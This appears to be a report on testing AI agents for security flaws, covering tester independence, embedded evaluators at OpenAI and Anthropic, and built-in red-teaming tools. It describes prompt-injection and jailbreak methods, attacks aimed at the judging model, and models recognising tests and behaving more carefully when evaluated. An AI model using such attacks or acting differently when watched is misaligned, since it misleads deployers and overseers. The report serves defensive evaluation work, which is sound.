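OpenAI warns that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, because people may think of a scenario or a class of attack that it misses. CAISI's combination of software flaws and hijacking may be one such attack. GPT-Red learned to alter what an agent reads, so it would not normally look for a flaw in the software that connects the agent to a website.

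Developers and outside testers also find some of the same attacks. During training, GPT-Red learned to hijack agents with text that imitates their own reasoning. OpenAI considered this new at the time, and other researchers found it independently. Contestants had used a similar trick in spring 2025, and it had the highest success rate of any strategy in the later contest.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

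The overlap between the flaws that different testers find can help estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a developer's staff find 40 flaws in an agent. An outside team tests the same version separately and finds 30, of which 12 are also on the staff's list. The outsiders have found 12 of the insiders' 40 flaws, or 30%. If they are equally good at finding the rest, their 30 flaws are 30% of the total:

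total ≈ (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

Together, the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Chance alone makes this estimate rough. With an overlap of only 12 flaws, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 65 to 130 for the total number of flaws.

The larger danger is that the two searches are not independent. Teams that use the same automated attacker will tend to find the same flaws. An overlap of 20 instead of 12 would reduce the estimated total to 60, with only 10 unseen, even though the shared tool may miss dozens of others. Public contests have this problem too. Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants may have arrived at similar templates because they already knew the same techniques.

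The formula also underestimates the total when some flaws are harder to find than others, even if the teams share nothing. Suppose there are 100 flaws, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. The insiders find 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 40. The outsiders find 50% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 30. On average, 18 flaws will appear on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 67, which implies that 15 remain unseen, but the true number is 48. Most of those are hard flaws, which a determined attacker may be the first to find.

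Teams with different specialities bias the estimate the other way. If the insiders mostly attack the model and the outsiders mostly attack the software around it, they may find only four flaws in common, and the formula then gives a total of 300. A small overlap can therefore mean that many flaws remain, or just that the teams looked in different places.

The method also needs a rule for deciding when two findings are the same flaw. In the late 2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from the main count, so 63 slightly different versions of the simulation template counted as 63 successes, although a developer fixing the weakness might reasonably count them as one.

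To use capture-recapture on a real agent, a developer would have to give both teams the same version and fix nothing until both had finished. If the staff first fix the 40 flaws they found, the two teams' findings won't overlap and the formula can't produce an estimate. Delaying fixes is hard to justify once people are using the product, so the best time for such a trial is before release, although outsiders usually have the least time to test then.

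## How independent are outside testers?

An outside tester can be independent of a developer in one respect and depend on it in another. Six questions separate the main kinds of dependence:

- Who chooses the tester?
- Who pays for the test?
- Who grants access to the system?
- Who decides what the test covers?
- Who decides what the tester may publish?
- What else does the tester sell?

Laws define an independent auditor in their own ways, but a customer can ask of any test who chose the target and method, and whether the tester depends on the developer for access or money. A bug hunter chooses the target and method but has no special access, while a commercial firm may depend on the developer for its fee, its access and its next contract.

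### OpenAI's contracts with testers

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One excerpt lets testers use their findings for non-commercial research, but they must first submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpt does not limit OpenAI to those two reasons for refusing, although an unpublished part of the contract may.

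The contracts define confidential information broadly enough to include the tester's own work for OpenAI and the terms of the contract, so testers may need permission even to explain the conditions they worked under. Results from an unreleased model stay confidential until the model is released. A tester who finds a serious flaw therefore cannot warn the public before the launch, when a warning would be most useful.

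Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, is less restrictive. It ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research based on a version already available to the public. Under those terms, a researcher who hijacked a released agent could publish the attack without OpenAI's approval.

OpenAI's payments, which can include free use of its models, do not depend on the result, but even a fixed fee can influence a tester who hopes for more work. Suppose the developer invites a tester back with probability p after each job. The expected number of further jobs is:

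p + p² + p³ + … = p ÷ (1 − p)

As an invented example, if a tester that writes lenient reports has a 90% chance of being rehired after each job, it can expect nine more jobs. If harsh reports reduce that chance to 60%, it can expect only 1.5. A reputation for leniency may lose the tester other customers, but a change in its chance of being rehired can still matter more than the fee for any one test. A tester that works for free has a similar problem if it wants access to the next model.

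### METR's policy on payment

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, and it cannot accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, according to METR's *Updates*.

Several AI companies let METR use their models for free in its research, even when it is not evaluating one of their models, Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. METR could probably pay for this use itself, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the company refuses. Of the 22 risk assessments in METR's *Featured Research*, METR carried out 19 in partnership with companies. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

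METR's early agreements gave it much less independence than it has now. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's first work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations that should not be called audits. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of the work, METR had no right to report its findings to outsiders, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would affect the release.

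Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in larger industries. METR's policy removes one source of pressure, but few testers could raise enough in donations to follow it. Donors may also have their own views about which risks deserve attention. Donations are unlikely ever to pay for testing the thousands of ordinary agents that businesses use, so most of that work will need paying customers.

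### Three weeks inside OpenAI

In an embedded evaluation, outsiders work on a developer's premises or in its systems, with access to non-public information. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's controls over its agents.

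The pilot gave the testers far more access than most outsiders get, but much less freedom to publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the testers could not independently disclose what it had redacted. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a detail is missing because the testers thought it unimportant or because OpenAI removed it.

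OpenAI had a good reason to keep the full report private at first, since details of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker. That reason weakens once the company has fixed the flaws. OpenAI told the testers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the testers had not verified the fixes when they published.

METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack that summer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the researchers had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly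 less reliable than human researchers.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's investigation report. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it, though they say they removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that their decisions were also influenced by the worry that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

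It seems reasonable to call *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* independent. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and disclosed the pressures on them, which testers under OpenAI's control would have had little reason to do. One commenter concluded that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and withdraw the testers' access or free use of its models. METR and Redwood's account does show that a developer can influence a report without threatening anyone.

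### What followed the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Altman promised them "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies also signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement whose signatories promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. It does not specify how the evaluations should work.

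Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not want approval rights over the full text.

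Ten days later, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that comes close to the September pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within narrow limits, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

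Anthropic plans to give most other evaluators less freedom. Evaluators at the lowest of its three levels investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. The highest level, which METR has, adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest level. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. That gives SecureBio a reason to please the company it is reviewing, although it is reasonable for Anthropic to start cautiously with a new partner.

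Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic, unlike a bank, chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement. Anthropic requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

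This requirement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is part of the consulting company Accenture. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this kind of evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it benefits when customers trust the models. Faculty's work matters for agent security because it includes attacking Anthropic's models and testing their safeguards.

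OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
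| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

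Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain how redactions affect them. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

These terms are better than a general right of approval, but critics say the access falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An approved list may also leave out employees who could tell testers about problems the testers would not have thought to look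 for. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Other employees may be more careful about what they tell outside evaluators after dismissals at OpenAI, whatever the reason for them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

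The four assessments mostly examine whether OpenAI's models misbehave on their own and whether the company would notice. None focuses on whether a stranger's email or web page can hijack a customer's agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Embedded testers could also examine this, but the published agreements do not commit OpenAI to such a test.

### The worry about leaks

Companies fear that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to a competitor. Even an honest evaluator may find it hard to forget a useful training method when working at another company. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

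Both measures would reduce the risk of leaks but could make the tests less independent. An employee may not criticise a safety decision while a colleague is listening, so METR has asked for private interviews as one of its conditions for embedded work. A rule against working for several developers would make a small tester more dependent on the one it chose and prevent it from noticing that two companies have the same flaw.

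Evaluators can protect secrets in less restrictive ways. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR's team embedded at Anthropic also works separately from METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

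No policy completely removes the risk of sharing confidential material with an evaluator. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. Before sharing source code, a developer can reasonably ask an evaluator to prove that its security is good enough. But if a tester thinks a particular training method makes an agent easier to hijack, the developer may want to protect as a trade secret the information that readers need to judge that claim. A sensible compromise is to let the tester state that a redaction weakens its evidence.

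### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that choosing and paying testers differently can change their results comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to submit environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the others in the old one.

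In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more when these checks showed their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people.

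The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, relative to plants in the old system. Honest reports presumably made it riskier to break the rules. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed.

The lesson about incentives should also apply to security testing, because a testing firm that depends on its customer for work has a reason to report good news. But a second test is harder to interpret in security. A second team can measure a chimney's true emissions, but if a second security team hijacks an agent that the first team failed to hijack, the first team may have been dishonest, careless or just unlucky.

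Fixed fees alone could make security tests worse. Gujarat's auditors mainly had to report a measurement truthfully, but a security tester has to search for flaws and may stop early if the fee is the same regardless of effort. The customer would need some way to check how thoroughly the tester searched.

A customer could check how thorough a tester is by planting known flaws in a copy of the agent. Suppose the customer plants ten flaws and expects a competent tester to find at least six. If the finds are independent, a thorough tester with an 80% chance of finding each flaw would pass about 97% of the time, while a careless one with a 30% chance would pass about 5% of the time. The method works only if the planted flaws resemble real ones and the tester cannot recognise them as planted.

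Gujarat's system also relied on a legal duty to submit audits, a regulator that could enforce the new rules and a large supply of auditors. The market for testing leading models has only a handful of qualified evaluators and no body that can assign them. The market for testing ordinary business agents is closer to Gujarat's, because many companies sell agents for similar tasks and many firms could test them with access to a standard deployment. A large customer, an insurer or an industry association could pay for the tests and assign the testers without waiting for a law.

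### Testers that sell defences

A tester that also sells a defence has another reason to distort its results. Before a sale, it gains by finding alarming flaws, particularly ones that its own product blocks. After the sale, it has a reason to play down bad results, because they make its product look ineffective. Check Point, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks all face this problem.

An outside tester that also sells security products has a reason to recommend them over other fixes. If a company's email assistant follows instructions hidden in messages, the company could buy the tester's filter or remove the assistant's access to private files while it reads messages from strangers. Removing access may be cheaper and more reliable, but the tester earns nothing from it. The company can reduce this bias by asking the tester to report every successful attack and list possible fixes before mentioning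 a product. It can then have another firm test whatever it buys.

A tester can also have a stake in the test. Irregular, for example, assesses models and has supplied a test environment, so it may have to judge results that depend on its own software.

Customers should examine any tester's claim to be independent, as Adversa AI's AIRQ rating of 100 agents shows. The rating is based largely on public claims and needs no special access, so the agents' makers have less power over it than OpenAI has over an embedded tester. But Adversa chose the scoring rules, and it sells security products that poor ratings could lead customers to buy.

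The ratings may still be right. To check them, a customer would need to know which of the rated companies are Adversa's clients, and whether the rules give extra credit for the kinds of defences Adversa sells. Another organisation could also apply the same rules to a sample of the agents and compare the scores. Even matching scores would mostly reflect what the makers claim about their defences. Someone would still have to attack the agents to learn whether those defences work.

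### Ways to make testers more independent

The main proposals deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | No single developer decides whether the tester gets paid | Developers still control access |
| Assigned testers | Developers cannot pick someone lenient | Someone needs the authority to assign them |
| Cooling-off periods | Testers have less reason to please a future employer | Testers may still want another contract |
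| AEF-1 | Testers can negotiate from common minimum conditions | Developers can refuse them |

Pooled funding could come from developers, customers or taxpayers. If developers pay in proportion to their revenue and have no say over individual grants, a tester can criticise one of them without losing its income. However, the largest developers would provide most of the money and could threaten to leave a voluntary pool. Public funding avoids that threat but brings political pressure. Any pool also needs a competent body to distribute the money, or testers who write good applications will get more of it than those who find flaws.

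Assigning testers at random works best when many of them can do the job. For leading models, a random choice could send a biology specialist to test a browser agent. Choosing at random among qualified teams would be more practical, as would letting the developer reject one candidate and explain why in public.

A cooling-off period stops people from moving directly between a tester and the companies it tests. A year's wait would make testers less tempted to soften a report in the hope of a job. It would also keep experienced people out of a field that has only a few hundred of them, and developers' former employees often understand the systems best. Having testers disclose their recent employers and stay off reports about them would exclude fewer people, but would do little about the influence of jobs they hope to get later.

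AEF-1, from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for access, transparency and independence in third-party evaluations. METR's *Careers* mentions that METR contributed to it. A common standard helps small testers because each one no longer has to negotiate basic rights alone. Readers can also compare a tester's contract with the standard, if the tester discloses where its terms fell short. But evaluators helped write the standard, and they may overlook weaknesses in their own methods. The standard also cannot bind a developer that is free to choose another tester.

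Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers have signed a public letter setting out similar minimum conditions, including control over findings and protection from retaliation. Developers would find these conditions harder to refuse if all the main evaluators insisted on them. At present, if an evaluator refuses bad terms, the developer may give access instead to another evaluator that accepts them.

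### What close cooperation achieves

Developers and many evaluators have a good answer to these criticisms, which is that a tester with no relationship to the developer may be independent but learn very little. Access from OpenAI helped CAISI find the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and helped UK AISI find weaknesses in the biological safeguards. OpenAI then made fixes. A public report by someone without that access might have had less effect.

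Developers can also come to trust testers with experience. METR began with confidential pilots and now has a team at Anthropic that can publish without the company's approval. If METR had refused all the early agreements, developers might never have learned that they could safely share more. This is a strong reason to accept imperfect terms in a pilot, especially when the tester discloses them.

The argument works better for finding flaws than for judging whether a product is safe. If a cooperating tester reports a working attack, the developer can reproduce it, so the tester's independence hardly matters. But readers can trust a report of no serious flaws only if they believe the tester searched hard and could have published a bad result. Developers could make such reports easier to trust by giving testers the right to check repairs later and publish whether they worked. OpenAI could start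 with the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in July and August.

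## What changes when testing is built into the agent platform?

Outside testers often have to negotiate for access. A company that tests an agent on the platform where it already runs avoids this, because the platform holds the agent's instructions, tools and logs. The drawback is that the platform's vendor also supplies the test, and often the model and the guardrails too.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

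On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses. Promptfoo was two years old and had 23 employees. Webster and D'Angelo report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it. The companies did not disclose the price, but CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* cites an estimate that Promptfoo was worth about $119 million.

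Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes modules called plugins, each of which generates one kind of hostile request, such as attempts to obtain personal data. Other modules, called strategies, determine how to deliver the requests, for instance in code or over a long conversation. Promptfoo then sends each request to the customer's application, and a language model assesses the response. If the attack fails, Promptfoo uses the response to generate a better attack, and repeats this until one succeeds or it reaches a limit. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* adds tests of whether an attacker can reach data or functions that an agent's permissions should block.

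OpenAI planned to build this technology into Frontier, the platform it had launched in February for companies to build and run agents. Frontier would automatically test agents for prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools and breaches of company policy. It would also keep test reports so customers could follow changes over time. OpenAI promised to continue the open-source project, and Promptfoo's founders promised to keep supporting models from many companies.

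The purchase apparently closed within a week, since Promptfoo announced on 16 March that it had joined OpenAI. In August the software still had its MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. In October, Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* still explained how to use a Claude model to judge the results. Both promises have therefore held so far. If OpenAI abandoned the project, other programmers could continue developing the existing code, but they would not have the parts that run on Promptfoo's servers.

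It is less clear what has happened to the plans for Frontier. OpenAI gave no timetable for them in March. By August, it was offering large customers a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming for their applications and agents. OpenAI's *Red teaming* does not connect the service with Frontier. Customers need OpenAI's written permission to use the service to look for flaws in open-source or other third-party code. This rule makes the service harder to use as a hacking tool, but most agents contain code from other companies, so a customer may need OpenAI's consent to test part of its own agent.

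### How a built-in test works

Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source toolkit for building agents, includes experimental red teaming functions. Its *Red teaming quickstart* demonstrates them on a bank's customer-support assistant that is instructed to reveal account numbers only to the account holder.

The software first reads the assistant's instructions and list of tools to identify which kinds of harm are possible. It then writes several test cases for each kind. Each case gives the attacker a goal, such as persuading the assistant to reveal another customer's balance, and states what would count as success.

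An attacking model then pursues each goal using published techniques. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, while GOAT lets the attacking model switch between tricks as the conversation develops. The software builds a fresh copy of the assistant for every attack, so no copy retains anything from an earlier attack. But it doesn't isolate the copies from other systems. If their tools connect to the bank's real database, a successful attack could change real records, so the bank has to provide test accounts and invented data.

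Another model reads the whole conversation and the record of tool calls, and scores the attack from 0 to 1. By default, a score of 0.3 or more counts as a breach. The guide includes this sample report:

| Test case | Crescendo | GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data, case 1 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Sensitive data, case 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Prompt injection | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Four of the six attacks count as breaches, and every test case has at least one. A bank that used only Crescendo would have found a single breach. If it had set the threshold at 0.5, the assistant would have passed the prompt injection case. Small choices in the set-up can therefore determine whether an agent passes.

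The bank can save the test cases and run them automatically whenever the assistant changes, then block the new version if it fails. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* recommend a risk score from 0 to 10 for such decisions. But a rule that blocks every version with a reported breach needs a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly reports a breach in 1% of the attacks that an agent resists, a perfectly secure version would fail a 100-attack test 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). A team that keeps seeing false alarms will be tempted to raise the threshold or ignore the results. It would do better to have a person check each reported breach before blocking the release.

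In the saved tests, the attacking model adapts its messages to the assistant's replies, but its goals stay the same. So if the bank gives the assistant a tool for making payments, somebody has to generate new test cases for it. The bank can also save each report and compare it with later ones, though Strands Agents warns that scores may shift between versions of its software.

### What a tool outside the platform can see

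Many external tools only have access to an agent's endpoint, the address where programs send requests and get replies. Suppose such a tool tests the email assistant that forwards contracts to a stranger and then gives its user an ordinary summary. The tool receives only the summary, so it records that the agent resisted the attack. A built-in test also has the trace, so its judge can see the call that sent the contracts.

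An external tool can get the same information if the deployer supplies it. Promptfoo improved its support for traces in late 2025, before the sale, and some of its attacks now use them. The deployer still has to connect the traces and describe the agent's purpose, while built-in software can read the agent's configuration directly. The difference is mostly convenience, which matters for a test that should run every week.

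Built-in tests can miss attacks because they rely on the platform's records. If a bug keeps the runtime from logging a tool call, the judge can't take that call into account. An outside tester who controls the mailbox the agent sends stolen files to will see them arrive even if the log omits the call. A vendor's tests are also more likely to find mistakes in a customer's instructions than flaws in the vendor's runtime, because customers configure the tests to attack their agents, not the platform.

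### Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce

Other platform vendors also offer tests, but not all of them attack the agent. Besides Strands, Amazon offers Bedrock Guardrails, a runtime defence that detects prompt attacks. TechInformed lists it among the competitors to OpenAI's plans for that reason, although it is not a test.

Microsoft released a preview of its AI Red Teaming Agent in April 2025. It automates attacks with PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source attack tool, and reports how often they succeed. Microsoft also advises companies to switch on automatic security scans and check that runtime protection is working before they give an agent to more employees.

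Agent evaluation in Google's Vertex AI platform mainly measures whether an agent gives good answers and takes sensible steps to reach them. Salesforce's Testing Center for Agentforce agents, announced in November 2024, generates large numbers of simulated requests and checks whether the agent chooses the right subject and action. Both products can reveal that an agent has stopped doing its job after an update, which a security test may miss. But an agent can handle every ordinary request correctly and still follow instructions in a malicious email, so a good score in either product is not evidence of security.

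Even the products that do attack agents may leave out the attack that matters most, indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email. Strands Agents describes its attacks as jailbreaks, and they reach the agent as messages from a hostile user. Testing an email with hidden instructions takes more work, because the deployer has to put the email where the agent will read it. A customer could easily see hundreds of attacks fail in such a product and still know little about how the agent handles indirect prompt injection.

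### One test a year or one a week

Suppose a company changes its agent every week by rewording its instructions, adding a tool or switching to a newer model. An annual outside test then covers only one of the year's 52 configurations. A flaw that appears at a random time will exist for six months on average before the next test. If somebody introduces a flaw in March and accidentally removes it in April, the company may never learn that its customers were exposed.

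The company does not control all of these changes. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, except in urgent cases, but preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI scheduled the original GPT-5 for removal from its API on 11 December 2026. Any customer still using it had to move its agent to another model, which may react differently to the same attack.

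Frequent automated tests can make up for being less thorough, as long as their failures are a matter of luck. Suppose a weekly test has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, depending on which attacks it happens to generate. If the weeks are independent, the chance of finding the flaw within half a year is:

1 − 0.9^26 ≈ 94%

But if the software cannot generate the right kind of attack, it will miss the flaw every week, and 52 good results will give the company false confidence. An automated test could easily miss an attack like CAISI's on ChatGPT Agent, which combined software flaws with hijacking. An annual test by experts is therefore still useful, especially for the parts of an agent that rarely change, such as its permissions and password storage.

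### Who decides what counts as a failure

A vendor that supplies both the agent platform and the test has a reason to define failure leniently, because a customer who sees many failures may blame the platform. The vendor chooses the attacks, the judge's instructions and the default threshold for failure. Most customers will probably keep the defaults, since changing them well takes expertise in attacking agents.

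The deployer runs the test itself and sees every result, so the vendor cannot leave out the bad ones, as it could in its advertising. The deployer also has a strong interest in finding flaws, because its own data will leak if the agent fails.

Promptfoo gives deployers a lot of control over the results. According to Promptfoo's *About the Grader*, the judging model uses the deployer's description of the agent's purpose to judge whether a response is acceptable. The deployer can add instructions, which override the standard rules when the two conflict. For example, a bank may add an instruction that the agent should describe investment funds but never recommend one. Without it, the model might fail every conversation about funds.

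The same freedom lets a deployer weaken the test. Staff can change a failure to a pass by hand, and customers of the paid version can revise the rules and have the judge score an old test again. Both functions help correct mistakes, but a team facing a launch deadline could also use them to get its agent approved. A company can reduce this risk by letting the agent's builders dispute a result but requiring somebody else to approve the change.

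One of the best arguments for Promptfoo is that its code is open, so customers can check the vendor's choices. Anyone can read its grading rules or replace them. A customer could also run Promptfoo against agents built on OpenAI's models and on Anthropic's to see whether the rules treat them equally. Being able to check matters more now that OpenAI owns Promptfoo, because companies use it to compare OpenAI's models with competitors' models.

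But the attacks are only partly open. The plugin for indirect prompt injection and several of the strongest attack strategies need Promptfoo's servers, so users can inspect the attacks they receive but not the system that writes them. By default, users without an OpenAI account or another suitable login also send the agent's replies to those servers for grading. A company that tests a Claude agent this way gives information about the agent to a subsidiary of Anthropic's main competitor. Large customers can pay for a version that runs everything on their own computers.

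### When one model attacks, acts and judges

In Strands, the attacker and the judge both use a Claude model by default. If the agent also runs on Claude, all three share a model family, so the attacker may not generate the tricks that Claude is bad at detecting, and the judge may not detect the ones that work. Claude also sometimes refuses to act as the attacker. Strands reports these refusals as errors, and a user who counted them as successful defences would overestimate the agent's security.

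Research on language models as judges gives some reason for this worry. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4 tended to prefer its own summaries of news articles to those written by other models and by people. The preference became stronger when the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges also favour other models that make mistakes similar to their own. Using a different model from the same family may therefore not help much.

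Neither study tested judges of security, and it is easier to decide whether an agent sent a file than whether a summary is good. Still, a small bias could change the results a lot. Suppose an agent falls for 20 of 100 attacks. A judge that misses 10% of the successful attacks would count 18. If the judge shares the agent's weaknesses and misses half of them, it would count only 10, and the same agent would look almost twice as secure.

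The judge also has to read the text of the attack. If a hidden instruction caused the agent to treat forwarding the contracts as part of its task, the same words may cause a judge built on the same model to make the same mistake. An attacker could add a sentence addressed to the judge.

For many attacks, the deployer can avoid these problems by using an ordinary program as the judge. For example, a program can check whether the agent sent an email to an address outside the company, and hidden instructions can't change its verdict. A model is more useful when the rule is vague, such as a ban on giving investment advice. The deployer can then use a model from another company and have a person check a sample of the verdicts, including some passes, because checking only the reported failures would never reveal attacks that the judge missed.

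Users can easily change the judge in Promptfoo itself, but products that integrate it can limit the choice. Microsoft built Promptfoo's red teaming into GenAIScript, its tool for writing AI scripts, and in October 2025 that version accepted only judges from OpenAI or Microsoft's own OpenAI service. Promptfoo has also described the relevant setting inconsistently, as controlling both the attacker and the judge in one place and only the judge in another. Users who want different models in the two roles should check the logs to see which ones ran.

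An agent's attack success rate may also rise after a company adopts a new judge, even if the agent is no worse than before. In May 2026, Promptfoo's default judge was GPT-5, which OpenAI planned to retire in December. A company can check whether the judge caused the rise by having the new one rescore some old transcripts.

### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would with real users, which would make the measured attack success rate too low. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, did much better than chance, though not as well as people. The models were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chatbots. Newer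 models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, may be even better at recognising tests.

A model is less likely to recognize a built-in test as a test. An outside laboratory usually has to invent a company, with its employees and files, and a model may notice that the details don't fit together. A deployer can use the agent's actual instructions and tools. It can also take a past session, replace the private information, and insert one malicious email among the genuine ones. The model then has little evidence, apart from the attack itself, that anything is unusual.

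Vendors' automatic tests may not work this way. If a test gives a fresh copy of an agent an empty memory, a few invented customers and a user who keeps asking for other people's account numbers, the agent may recognise it as easily as a laboratory test. To see whether recognition affects the results, a deployer could run the same attacks in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one. If the agent resists the attacks much better in the artificial setting, the deployer should not rely on tests of that kind.

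### Agents that span several platforms

A test built into one platform can miss an attack that passes through another. Suppose an agent on Frontier summarizes a company's incoming invoices and sends each summary to a Salesforce agent, which arranges payment. An attacker hides a false account number in an invoice, and the Frontier agent copies it into the summary. A test on Frontier would probably classify the summary as harmless text, and a test on Salesforce would start from a summary that appears to come from a trusted agent. Both agents could pass their tests, and the company could still pay the attacker.

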